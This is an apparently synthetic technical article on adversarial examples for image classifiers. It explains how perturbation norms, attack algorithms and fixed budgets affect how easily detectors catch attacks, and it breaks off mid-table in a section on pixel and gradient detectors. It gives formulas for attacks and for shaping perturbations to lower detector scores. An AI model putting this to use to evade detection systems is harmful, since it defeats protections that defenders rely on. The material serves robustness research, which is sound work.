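# How the norm that bounds an adversarial perturbation affects how easily the attack is detected

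## The three norms, the attacks that use them, and what detectors measure

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabels it. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. One defence is a detector, a second program that flags altered images before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. How well detectors work seems to depend on how the attacker limited the alteration. In many experiments, they catch almost every attack that caps the change to any one pixel value, but do little better than chance against attacks that keep the Euclidean length of the whole alteration small.

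### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the widely used Inception v3 network takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes a grey level about 0.004.

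The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, x′ is still a valid image and the classifier mislabels x′. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label, which generally takes a larger perturbation.

Three measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

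- The infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Its square is the perturbation energy.
- The L0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0, however large each change is.

For an image of five values, the perturbation δ = (1, −1, 3, −5, 0), in grey levels, has an infinity norm of 5, an L2 norm of √(1 + 1 + 9 + 25 + 0) = 6 and an L0 norm of 4. Limiting one norm only loosely restricts the others. The perturbation (5, −5, 5, −5, 5) has the same infinity norm as δ but an L2 norm of about 11.2, and (0, 0, 0, 6, 0) has the same L2 norm as δ but changes only one value.

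L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, and researchers count it in different ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, while some earlier work counted each value separately. They treat all three norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two images look to a person.

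### Fixed budget or smallest change

Attacks also differ in what they optimise. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks that use the classifier's gradients, divides these attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack maximises the classifier's error while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the experimenter sets the limit ε in advance. A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest ‖δ‖ that makes the classifier's label wrong.

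The difference matters for detection because a fixed-budget attack keeps raising the error after the label changes. It usually reaches the limit, so the experimenter's choice of ε determines the perturbation's size. With a minimum-norm attack, the size depends on the classifier and the image, and the result lies just across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes.

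Either family can work with any of the norms, and a fixed-budget attack can imitate the other family if it is run repeatedly with different values of ε. To compare the families, Cinà and colleagues did this for each fixed-budget attack, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowing the range to find the smallest ε that worked.

### Infinity-norm attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image, keep only the sign of each entry, and take one step:

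x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. Each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, however sensitive the classifier is to it, unless its gradient is exactly zero or the change would take it outside the valid range. The method works because thousands of tiny changes, all pushing the loss in the same direction, add up to a large change in the output. In the best-known example, ε is a single grey level. The MNIST experiments used 0.25, a quarter of the whole range.

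*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a variant that steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so each input value changes in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to it.

The basic iterative method, BIM, repeats the sign step and clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, changed every value by one grey level per step and used enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the permitted range. A value changes by ±ε in total if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, but the change can be anywhere in between if the sign varies.

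Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the permitted range, often with several restarts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack for testing and training robust networks. An L2 version projects onto a Euclidean ball.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is a package of four attacks designed to run without manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. The fourth, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, but the package runs at a fixed ε and counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds within that bound. On CIFAR-10, the usual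 settings are 8/255 under the infinity norm and 0.5 under L2.

### L2 attacks

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the image. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b, the shortest path to the boundary is δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², which changes each input value in proportion to its weight. Real networks are not linear, so the attack takes that step, linearises again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure it has crossed the boundary.

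The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack puts the size of the change and the label into one objective. For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. They write x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 automatically. The function f falls as the target class catches up with its strongest rival. With κ = 0 there is nothing further to gain once the target draws level; a larger κ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, at the price of a larger perturbation. A binary search sets the constant c, which trades distance against misclassification.

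Suppose the logits change linearly, and let gᵢ be the amount by which f falls per unit of change in pixel value i. Minimising Σδᵢ² − cΣgᵢδᵢ then gives δᵢ = c·gᵢ/2. A pixel value with a tenth of another's influence on f therefore gets a tenth of the change, whereas FGSM would change both by ε.

The resulting changes are very small. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks with a randomly chosen target had a mean L2 norm of 0.33, or a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 grey levels per value. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the mean was 0.32, spread over 268,203 values. In an image file with whole-number values, a change of that size can alter at most about one value in forty. Rounding to grey levels can therefore undo such an attack. When it did, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

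Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) reaches similar results faster. Each step follows the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a set length, which shrinks if the perturbation fooled the classifier and grows if it didn't. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), 100 iterations of DDN on MNIST came within 5 per cent of the norm that the Carlini-Wagner attack took 54,007 iterations to find.

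### L0 attacks

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters pixels greedily, two at a time. At each step it finds the pair that would most raise the target class's score while lowering the others, and sets both pixels to 0 or 255. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches a cap on the number of altered pixels.

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack starts by running the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then fixes the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification at its original value and runs the L2 attack again, repeating until the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, it needed to change 13 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 58 for JSMA.

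The one-pixel attack fixes the budget at a single pixel and uses an evolutionary search to find the position and colour that most mislead the classifier. Other fixed-budget L0 attacks can change a chosen number of pixels. *σ-zero* (2024) introduced a minimum-norm attack and compared it with three of these fixed-budget attacks: Sparse-RS, PGD-L0 and Sparse-PGD.

| Norm | Fixed-budget attacks | Minimum-norm attacks | Typical effect on a pixel value |
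|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner infinity-norm attack | Nearly every value moves, many by the full limit |
| L2 | PGD and AutoAttack in their L2 versions | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner L2, DDN | Values move roughly in proportion to their influence |
| L0 | One-pixel attack, Sparse-RS, PGD-L0, Sparse-PGD | JSMA, Carlini-Wagner L0 | Most values stay the same and a few change a great deal |

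### Norm and size vary together

Most detection studies take their infinity-norm attacks from the fixed-budget column of the table and their L2 attacks from the minimum-norm column. In *Feature Squeezing*, a fairly typical study, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a detector on FGSM and BIM under the infinity norm and on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner under L2. They also included the Carlini-Wagner infinity-norm attack, which many other studies leave out. This attack gradually lowers the limit on the size of every change until no solution remains.

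FGSM's perturbations can be much larger than DeepFool's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks, with FGSM set to the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90 per cent of images. Measured by L2 norm relative to the image, FGSM's perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's on a CIFAR-10 network and roughly 25 times as large on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. Detection studies often set ε higher than this minimum.

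An infinity-norm attack does not have to be large, though. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner version needed a maximum change of about 3.3 grey levels for a random target and about 2.3 for the easiest target. The customary AutoAttack budget on the same dataset is 8 grey levels, which makes sense for testing networks trained to resist attack. Against an ordinary network, it is much more than the attacker needs, and a detector can use all of the excess.

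A detection rate measured at one ε doesn't show how detection changes with perturbation size. Tests of classifier accuracy at a single ε have a similar limitation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that moving ε away from its customary value changed the position of nearly every defence in a standard ranking. It instead uses minimum-norm attacks to measure accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes.

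### Two kinds of detector

A pixel-domain detector uses the image, or features computed from it, without using the attacked classifier. Many start from the residual, the difference between each pixel's value and the value predicted from its neighbours. Others use the image's frequency spectrum, or methods from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images through small changes to pixel values. The success of all these detectors depends on how much the perturbation stands out from the image's own texture and noise.

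A response-based detector measures how a model reacts to the image. Feature squeezing (Xu et al.) runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, which have fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Other detectors of this kind measure the model's inner-layer activations, its gradients, or the margin between its two highest scores.

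Pixel-domain and response-based detectors probably fail on different attacks. A smaller perturbation is harder for a pixel-domain detector to find. But a minimum-norm example also sits very close to the decision boundary, which can make it detectable. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on classifiers with a random component because its examples lie so near the boundary that a small variation in the classifier is likely to restore the correct label. A response-based detector can test for this instability, which a PGD example far inside the wrong class may not have.

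*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), draws two further distinctions that affect how to read a result. It separates detectors trained on attacked images from those trained only on clean images. A detector trained on attacked images may have learned the traces of one particular attack. The survey also groups attackers by what they know. Most published detection rates are for attackers who are unaware of the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and builds an attack to evade both it and the classifier.

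### Detection measures

Most detectors output a score and flag an image when the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share missed, so the two add up to one. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images.

The AUC, or area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rate, covers all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The F1 score depends on one threshold. It is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged images that really are attacked:

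F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of attacks caught, false alarms and attacks missed.

A detector's F1 score depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a test set has 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images, and a detector flags 900 of the attacked ones and 50 of the clean ones. Its true-positive rate is 90 per cent, its false-positive rate is 5 per cent and its F1 is about 0.92. If the same detector is used on a service where one image in a thousand is an attack, then among 100,000 images it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, and its F1 drops to about 0.03. On a balanced test set, even a detector that flags every image gets an F1 of 0.67.

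For practical use, the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more informative than the AUC. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, suggest that a defender would probably need a false-positive rate well below 1 per cent. A detector with a respectable AUC can still catch very few adversarial examples at that rate.

Suppose a detector catches nearly all PGD examples at 8/255 and almost no Carlini-Wagner L2 examples. The norm may be responsible, because sign steps shift nearly every value regardless of the image. Or the PGD perturbations may simply be larger, in which case an L2 attack with the same energy would be just as easy to catch. Placement could matter as well, since the same energy can be spread over the whole image or concentrated in a few pixels. Because size and placement usually vary with the norm, an experiment has to hold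 one of these factors fixed while varying another to separate their effects.

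## One linear classifier attacked under each norm

For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation under each norm has a short formula, which shows exactly how the norm shapes the perturbation. Comparing the formulas shows how much energy the norm adds and how much more a fixed budget adds. A simple model of image noise then converts those energies into rough detection rates. The weights and noise are made up for illustration, and only the figures credited to named papers come from experiments.

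### The smallest perturbation under each norm

A linear classifier with two labels computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each of the n pixel values. It outputs one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. If a clean image has a score m > 0, called its margin, then adding a perturbation δ changes the score to m + w·δ, and the image reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −m.

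By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ is parallel to w. The smallest L2 perturbation is therefore

δ = −m w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is m/‖w‖₂. This is the DeepFool step for a linear classifier.

For the infinity norm, suppose no value may move by more than ε. The score falls furthest if every value moves the full ε against the sign of its weight. It then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ| is the L1 norm of the weights. Setting that fall equal to m gives

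δ = −m sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

Under L0, the attacker needs to change only one value if that value can move far enough. The value with the largest |wᵢ| needs the smallest change, −m/wᵢ. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so changing one is often not enough, and the attacker has to change others, starting with those that have large weights and room to move.

For a five-value example, let w = (3, −2, 1, −1, 1), in score per grey level, and m = 16. Then ‖w‖₂² = 16 and ‖w‖₁ = 8.

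| Norm to minimise | Perturbation (grey levels) | Largest change | L2 length | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−3, 2, −1, 1, −1) | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Infinity | (−2, 2, −2, 2, −2) | 2 | 4.5 | 20 |
| L0 | (−5.3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 28.4 |

All three perturbations lower the score by 16. The L2 perturbation has the least energy by definition, so the other two have at least as much.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula for the smallest perturbation under any Lp norm with p > 1. The perturbation changes each value in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where q = p/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so the changes are proportional to the sizes of the weights. As p grows towards infinity, the power falls to 0 and every value changes by the same amount. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the whole change ends up on the value with the largest weight.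 The perturbation's size is m/‖w‖_q in every case.

The formula ignores the pixel range. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, an attack that solves the same linear problem with the range included. If some values are already near 0 or 255 and can't move the full distance, the rest have to move further. DeepFool solves the problem without the range, then clips the result to fit.

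Attacks on real networks use these formulas locally, replacing w with the gradient of the difference between two logits. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) first estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the current margin by the matching norm of its gradient. Its L0 version then keeps only the largest components of the perturbation after each step (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*). The new attack in *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, starts from the same kind of estimate.

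At the true L2 minimum for a deep network, the perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it should be parallel to the gradient there, as it is for a linear classifier. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which is 1 when they are parallel. For DeepFool's perturbations, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a much larger network for CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool adds a step that turns the perturbation towards the gradient at the boundary, which raised the cosine on the larger network to 0.80. The linear solution is therefore a reasonable guide to the best L2 perturbations but a poor guide to the ones DeepFool finds.

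### How much energy the norm adds

The smallest L2 perturbation has energy m²/‖w‖₂². The smallest infinity-norm perturbation has energy n·m²/‖w‖₁². The margin cancels from their ratio:

energy ratio = n‖w‖₂² / ‖w‖₁²

The ratio depends on how uneven the weights are. It is 1 if they are all the same size and rises towards n as one comes to dominate.

Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average of wᵢ² is s² and the average of |wᵢ| is s√(2/π). For large n, the ratio is close to π/2, or about 1.57, so the infinity-norm perturbation is only about √1.57 ≈ 1.25 times as long as the L2 one.

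Changing a single value takes far more energy than the L2 solution. Among 3,072 Gaussian weights, the number for a CIFAR-10 image, the largest is typically about 3.7s. Changing only the input value with that weight takes 3,072/3.7², or about 220 times the L2 energy. The energy drops quickly as the attacker changes more values. If the attacker picks the k largest weights and changes the corresponding values in proportion to them, the energy is m² divided by the sum of those k squared weights. For the top 1 per cent of weights, about 31 values, this is 12 times the L2 minimum, and for the top 10 per cent it is 2.3 times. These figures assume no limit on pixel values. On a set of CIFAR-10 networks, the *σ-zero* attack had to change a median of between 9 and 43 values.

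The gradients of real networks seem to be somewhat more uneven than Gaussian weights. One sign comes from attacks that minimise the L1 norm of the perturbation, the sum of its absolute changes. For a linear classifier, the smallest L1 norm divided by the smallest L2 norm is ‖w‖₂/max|wᵢ|. This ratio is about 15 for 3,072 Gaussian weights and about 9 for Laplace-distributed weights, which have heavier tails. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports medians as low as 0.98 for L1 and 0.09 for L2 on an ordinary WRN-28-10, a ratio of about 11. With Laplace weights, the infinity-norm solution would have twice the energy of the L2 solution, compared with 1.57 times for Gaussian weights.

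On these estimates, the infinity norm multiplies the energy by 1.6 to 2 when both attacks stop as soon as they succeed. The choice of algorithm can matter more. On the same WRN-28-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median L2 length of 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, an eightfold difference in energy even though both attacks minimise the same norm.

### What a fixed budget adds

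Fixed-budget attacks continue after they succeed. If all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image change by 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the same change to all 150,528 values gives a length of 12.2. These lengths are upper limits, because clipping and reversals during the attack leave some values short of the full change.

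The smallest successful L2 perturbations are much shorter. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven attacks on ordinarily trained networks. The median in the table is also the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

| Attack | Median L2, CIFAR-10 (WRN-28-10) | Median L2, ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 |
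| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 |

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* introduced ALMA. The paper's own tests, which did not include DeepFool, gave median perturbations of 0.09 to 0.12 on the same CIFAR-10 architecture and 0.09 to 0.21 on ResNet-50. Networks trained to resist attack needed larger perturbations, with medians of 0.67 to 1.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 to 1.17 on ImageNet.

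Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation 17 times as long as the median length of 0.10, with about 300 times the energy. On a 224 × 224 image, the perturbation is about 120 times as long as that median and has nearly 15,000 times the energy. At 4/255, the usual infinity-norm budget for ImageNet, it still has about 3,700 times the energy.

In the linear model, the norm accounts for a factor of only 1.6 to 2 in the 300-fold gap on CIFAR-10. The remaining factor of at least 150 comes from the size of the budget.

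This also explains most of the difference that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw between FGSM and DeepFool. Gaussian weights predict that FGSM's sign perturbation should be 1.25 times as long as DeepFool's, but on a CIFAR-10 network it was about five times as long. FGSM used one ε for all images, so most received a larger perturbation than they needed. It also takes a single step, in a direction that may stop being the best one before the image reaches the boundary.

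The search method matters less, provided it takes more than one step. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close their perturbations came to the smallest that any tested attack had found, with 100 per cent as the best possible score. When they searched for the smallest ε that worked, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD scored 92.9 per cent under L2 on CIFAR-10, level with the minimum-norm attack DDN. FGSM, which takes a single step, scored only 62.9 per cent under the infinity norm, even with the search.

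The usual L2 and infinity-norm budgets don't match in energy either. On CIFAR-10, an infinity-norm attack at 8/255 can have 12 times the energy of an L2 attack at 0.5. On ImageNet, where the usual limits are 4/255 for the infinity norm and 3.0 for L2, the factor is about four.

### From energy to detection

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, borrow a model of detectability from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in images. In a clean image, the residual at position i follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σᵢ². A change of ℓᵢ grey levels shifts the mean to ℓᵢ and leaves the variance alone. The cost of the change, meaning how much it adds to the risk of detection, is

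cost = ℓᵢ² / σᵢ²

Up to a constant factor, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities at a residual of zero. A change of one grey level gives a value of 1 in clear sky, where σᵢ might be 1, but 0.01 in grass with σᵢ = 10.

Smooth regions therefore provide most of the evidence of a perturbation that moves every value equally. If half the values in an image have σᵢ = 2 and the other half have σᵢ = 8, the smooth half provides 94 per cent of the evidence.

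An attacker who wants to minimise total cost instead of energy should change each value in proportion to wᵢσᵢ². In the half-smooth image, with weights unrelated to texture, this perturbation has 1.8 times the energy of the L2 solution but less than a quarter of its cost. Bonnet and colleagues tried a restricted version of this on L2 PGD attacks, using the cost only to decide whether to round each value up or down to a whole grey level. The average L2 length rose from 84 to 100 grey levels, and the detection rate of a steganalysis network fell from 93.3 to 84.0 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The gain may have been modest because rounding leaves the attacker little freedom to move changes into textured areas.

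To estimate detection rates, let σ be the same everywhere, and suppose the defender knows it but doesn't know the sign or position of the changes. A natural test adds up the squared residuals:

T = Σ rᵢ² / σ²

For a clean image, T has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). A perturbation with root-mean-square size a raises the mean by n(a/σ)². Dividing by the standard deviation gives the shift:

shift = √(n/2) · (a/σ)²

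With n = 3,072 and σ = 5 grey levels, the model gives the following results. The last two columns treat T as Gaussian with the same spread for clean and attacked images.

| Perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour image | a (grey levels) | Shift (standard deviations) | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 grey levels | 8 | 100 | 1.00 | All |
| L2 length 0.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.00 | Nearly all |
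| Every value moves by 1 grey level | 1 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 22% |
| L2 length 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6% |
| L2 length 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 2% |

The familiar pattern appears even though the norm plays no special role. An infinity-norm attack at the usual budget is impossible to miss, and a minimum-norm L2 attack is nearly undetectable. But an L2 attack that uses its full budget of 0.5 is easy to detect, and an infinity-norm attack that changes each value by one grey level often goes undetected.

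The norm still has some effect when detection is possible but not certain. For a classifier with Gaussian weights whose smallest L2 perturbation has length 0.15, the smallest infinity-norm perturbation has 1.57 times the energy, so the shift rises from 0.75 to 1.17. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and the share of attacks caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate rises from 6 to 12 per cent. At the usual fixed budgets, a detector of this kind already catches nearly all attacks, so the same factor would make no visible difference.

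A defender who knew the exact pattern of the perturbation could detect it much more reliably by measuring how strongly the residuals match that pattern. A perturbation of L2 length 0.15, or 38.25 grey levels, would then shift the test statistic by 38.25/5, or about 7.7 standard deviations, instead of 0.75. For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation is parallel to w, so a defender who has the classifier knows what pattern to look for, while one who has only the pixels doesn't.

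### The effect of image size

Larger images can make the attack easier or harder to detect with the energy test, depending on what the attacker holds fixed. At a fixed ε, the perturbation has the same root-mean-square size in any image, and the shift grows with √n. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies n by 49 and the shift by 7. If every value moves by one grey level, the shift rises from 1.6, a weak signal, to 11, a clear one.

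At a fixed L2 length L, measured in grey levels, a = L/√n and the formula becomes

shift = L² / (σ²√(2n))

The shift now falls by a factor of 7, from 0.75 to 0.11 standard deviations for a perturbation of length 0.15, because the same energy is spread among 49 times as many noisy values. The published medians suggest that a roughly constant length is realistic for minimum-norm attacks. The best attacks had median lengths of 0.09 to 0.10 on both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet network, although differences between the networks could hide some effect of image size.

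An infinity-norm attack that stops at the boundary would follow the L2 pattern. With Gaussian weights and a smallest L2 length of 0.10, the smallest infinity-norm change is 0.58 grey levels per value on a 32 × 32 image and 0.08 on a 224 × 224 one. Saving the result in an ordinary image file would round changes this small. An ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels is almost 50 times the minimum for the 224 × 224 image. Larger images make the attack easier to detect if the attacker uses all of a fixed ε, but harder to detect if the attack stops at the boundary. The experiments with Fourier-spectrum detectors, in a later section, vary both image size and ε.

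### Where the model breaks down

The most doubtful assumption is that the defender knows σ. A perturbation multiplies the average squared residual by 1 + (a/σ)². At σ = 5, this factor is 3.6 for a change of 8 grey levels, 1.04 for a change of one grey level, and 1.02 for an L2 length of 0.15. The average squared residual varies by far more than 2 or 4 per cent among clean photographs. A defender who didn't know σ could not tell a grainy photograph from an attacked smooth one, or detect the small shifts in the table. More pixels wouldn't help, since at a fixed ε the percentage increase does not depend on n.

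Real residuals also have heavier tails than Gaussian noise, because prediction from neighbouring pixels fails at edges. If their kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, were 10 instead of the Gaussian 3, every shift in the table would shrink by about half. Edges matter even more for L0 attacks. When σ is 5, changing one value by 100 grey levels puts it 20 standard deviations from its prediction, a deviation that essentially never occurs in Gaussian noise. But an unaltered pixel at the outline of a dark object against a bright sky can be just as far off, so detectors for extreme pixels need to distinguish altered pixels from edges.

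The model also doesn't account for how neighbouring changes interact. It treats ℓᵢ as the change in the residual, but the perturbation also alters the neighbours used in the prediction. If a whole region becomes brighter by 8 grey levels, the residual changes only along the region's border, whereas if neighbouring values move in opposite directions, the change in the residual becomes larger.

Such relationships between neighbours can also give a detector information that an energy test does not use. Bonnet and colleagues used L2 PGD to attack EfficientNet-b0, an ImageNet classifier, with 224 × 224 images, increasing the distortion until each image fooled the network. After rounding, the average L2 length of the perturbations was 84 grey levels, or 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale. With σ = 5, the expected shift in the energy test is 0.51, which gives a detection rate of about 13 per cent at 5 per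 cent false positives. SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, detected 93.3 per cent of the attacked images.

A smaller σ could in principle account for the difference, because the energy test would also catch about 94 per cent at a σ of 2 grey levels, but SRNet evidently picked up something other than total energy. It had trained on FGSM examples, and it caught 93.5 per cent of the FGSM images from the same study. These were hardly easier for it to detect, even though their perturbations had an average length of 286 grey levels and so roughly 12 times the energy.

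## A pixel detector and a gradient detector with opposite weaknesses

In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) trained one detector on image pixels and another on the classifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10, the pixel detector separated infinity-norm attacks from clean images almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on L2 attacks. The gradient detector caught nearly all the L2 attacks but did much worse on some infinity-norm attacks. The researchers concluded that L2 examples differ intrinsically from clean images in their gradients, while infinity-norm examples differ visibly in their pixels. Other experiments suggest that much of the contrast comes from where the attacks stop and which examples the detectors learn from.

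### Input sensitivity

Li and colleagues define the input sensitivity of an image x as the L2 norm of the loss gradient at that image:

S(x, ŷ) = ‖∇ₓ L(x, ŷ)‖₂

Here ŷ is the classifier's predicted label, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to ŷ. A detector can compute S without the true label.

Suppose only two classes matter and the predicted class's logit exceeds its rival's by z. The predicted class then has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the chain rule gives

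S = (1 − p) · ‖∇ₓ z‖₂

The first factor, 1 − p, measures the classifier's doubt, and the second measures how steeply the logit gap z changes with the pixels. For a clean image with z = 7, p is about 0.9991 and 1 − p is about 0.0009. At the decision boundary, z = 0 and 1 − p = 0.5. If the gap is equally steep in both places, sensitivity is about 550 times higher at the boundary. With more classes, the gradient is a sum of similar terms, one for each rival class, weighted by that class's probability.

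A minimum-norm L2 attack ends at a point where sensitivity is high. DeepFool, DDN and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 all finish with the wrong label scoring only slightly higher than the next-highest label.

PGD with a fixed budget keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. In a linear classifier, an ε just large enough to reach the boundary lowers z from 7 to 0. Doubling that ε puts the wrong label ahead by 7, so the classifier is as confident as it was before the attack and the sensitivity is the same as for the clean image. At three times the minimum ε, the gap is 14 and the sensitivity is about a thousandth of the clean value. On CIFAR-10, the linear estimate of the smallest infinity-norm change was about 0.6 grey levels, and the usual budget is 8. Real networks are not linear, so the gap won't keep growing at this rate, but the budget is still far larger than the attack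 needs to bring the sensitivity below that of a clean image.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) similarly attributes the vanishingly small gradients in its own FGSM experiments to the network's output leveling off far from the decision boundary.

The calculation doesn't depend on the norm, although Li and colleagues suggest that infinity-norm attacks escape the gradient detector because they neither limit nor minimise the L2 norm. An L2 attack with a large budget would also end deep inside the wrong class, and an infinity-norm attack that stopped at its first success would end near the boundary.

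The argument supports only a tendency. Li and colleagues measure distance to the boundary in the network's last hidden layer, not in pixels, and the steepness of z varies from image to image. High sensitivity is also a sign of an uncertain classification, whatever the cause, and a clean image that is hard to classify has a small z too. *GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) used a related gradient measure to find ordinary mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 it separated them from correctly classified images with an AUC of 0.89.

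### The two detectors and the entropy rule

Li and colleagues attacked VGG11, a convolutional network, on MNIST, where its accuracy was 99.2 per cent, and CIFAR-10, where it was 84.4 per cent. They also attacked ResNet152, a much deeper network, on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, where its accuracy was 95.3 per cent. The infinity-norm attacks were FGSM and PGD, and the L2 attacks were DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN. In the main experiment, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the detectors.

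The pixel detector is a convolutional network that takes the image as input. The gradient detector takes the gradient map, which has one number for every input value, so it can use the pattern of the gradient as well as its length. Both are trained on clean images and attacked versions of them. The table gives their AUCs on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Norm | Pixel detector | Gradient detector | Combined |
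|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Infinity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | Infinity | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
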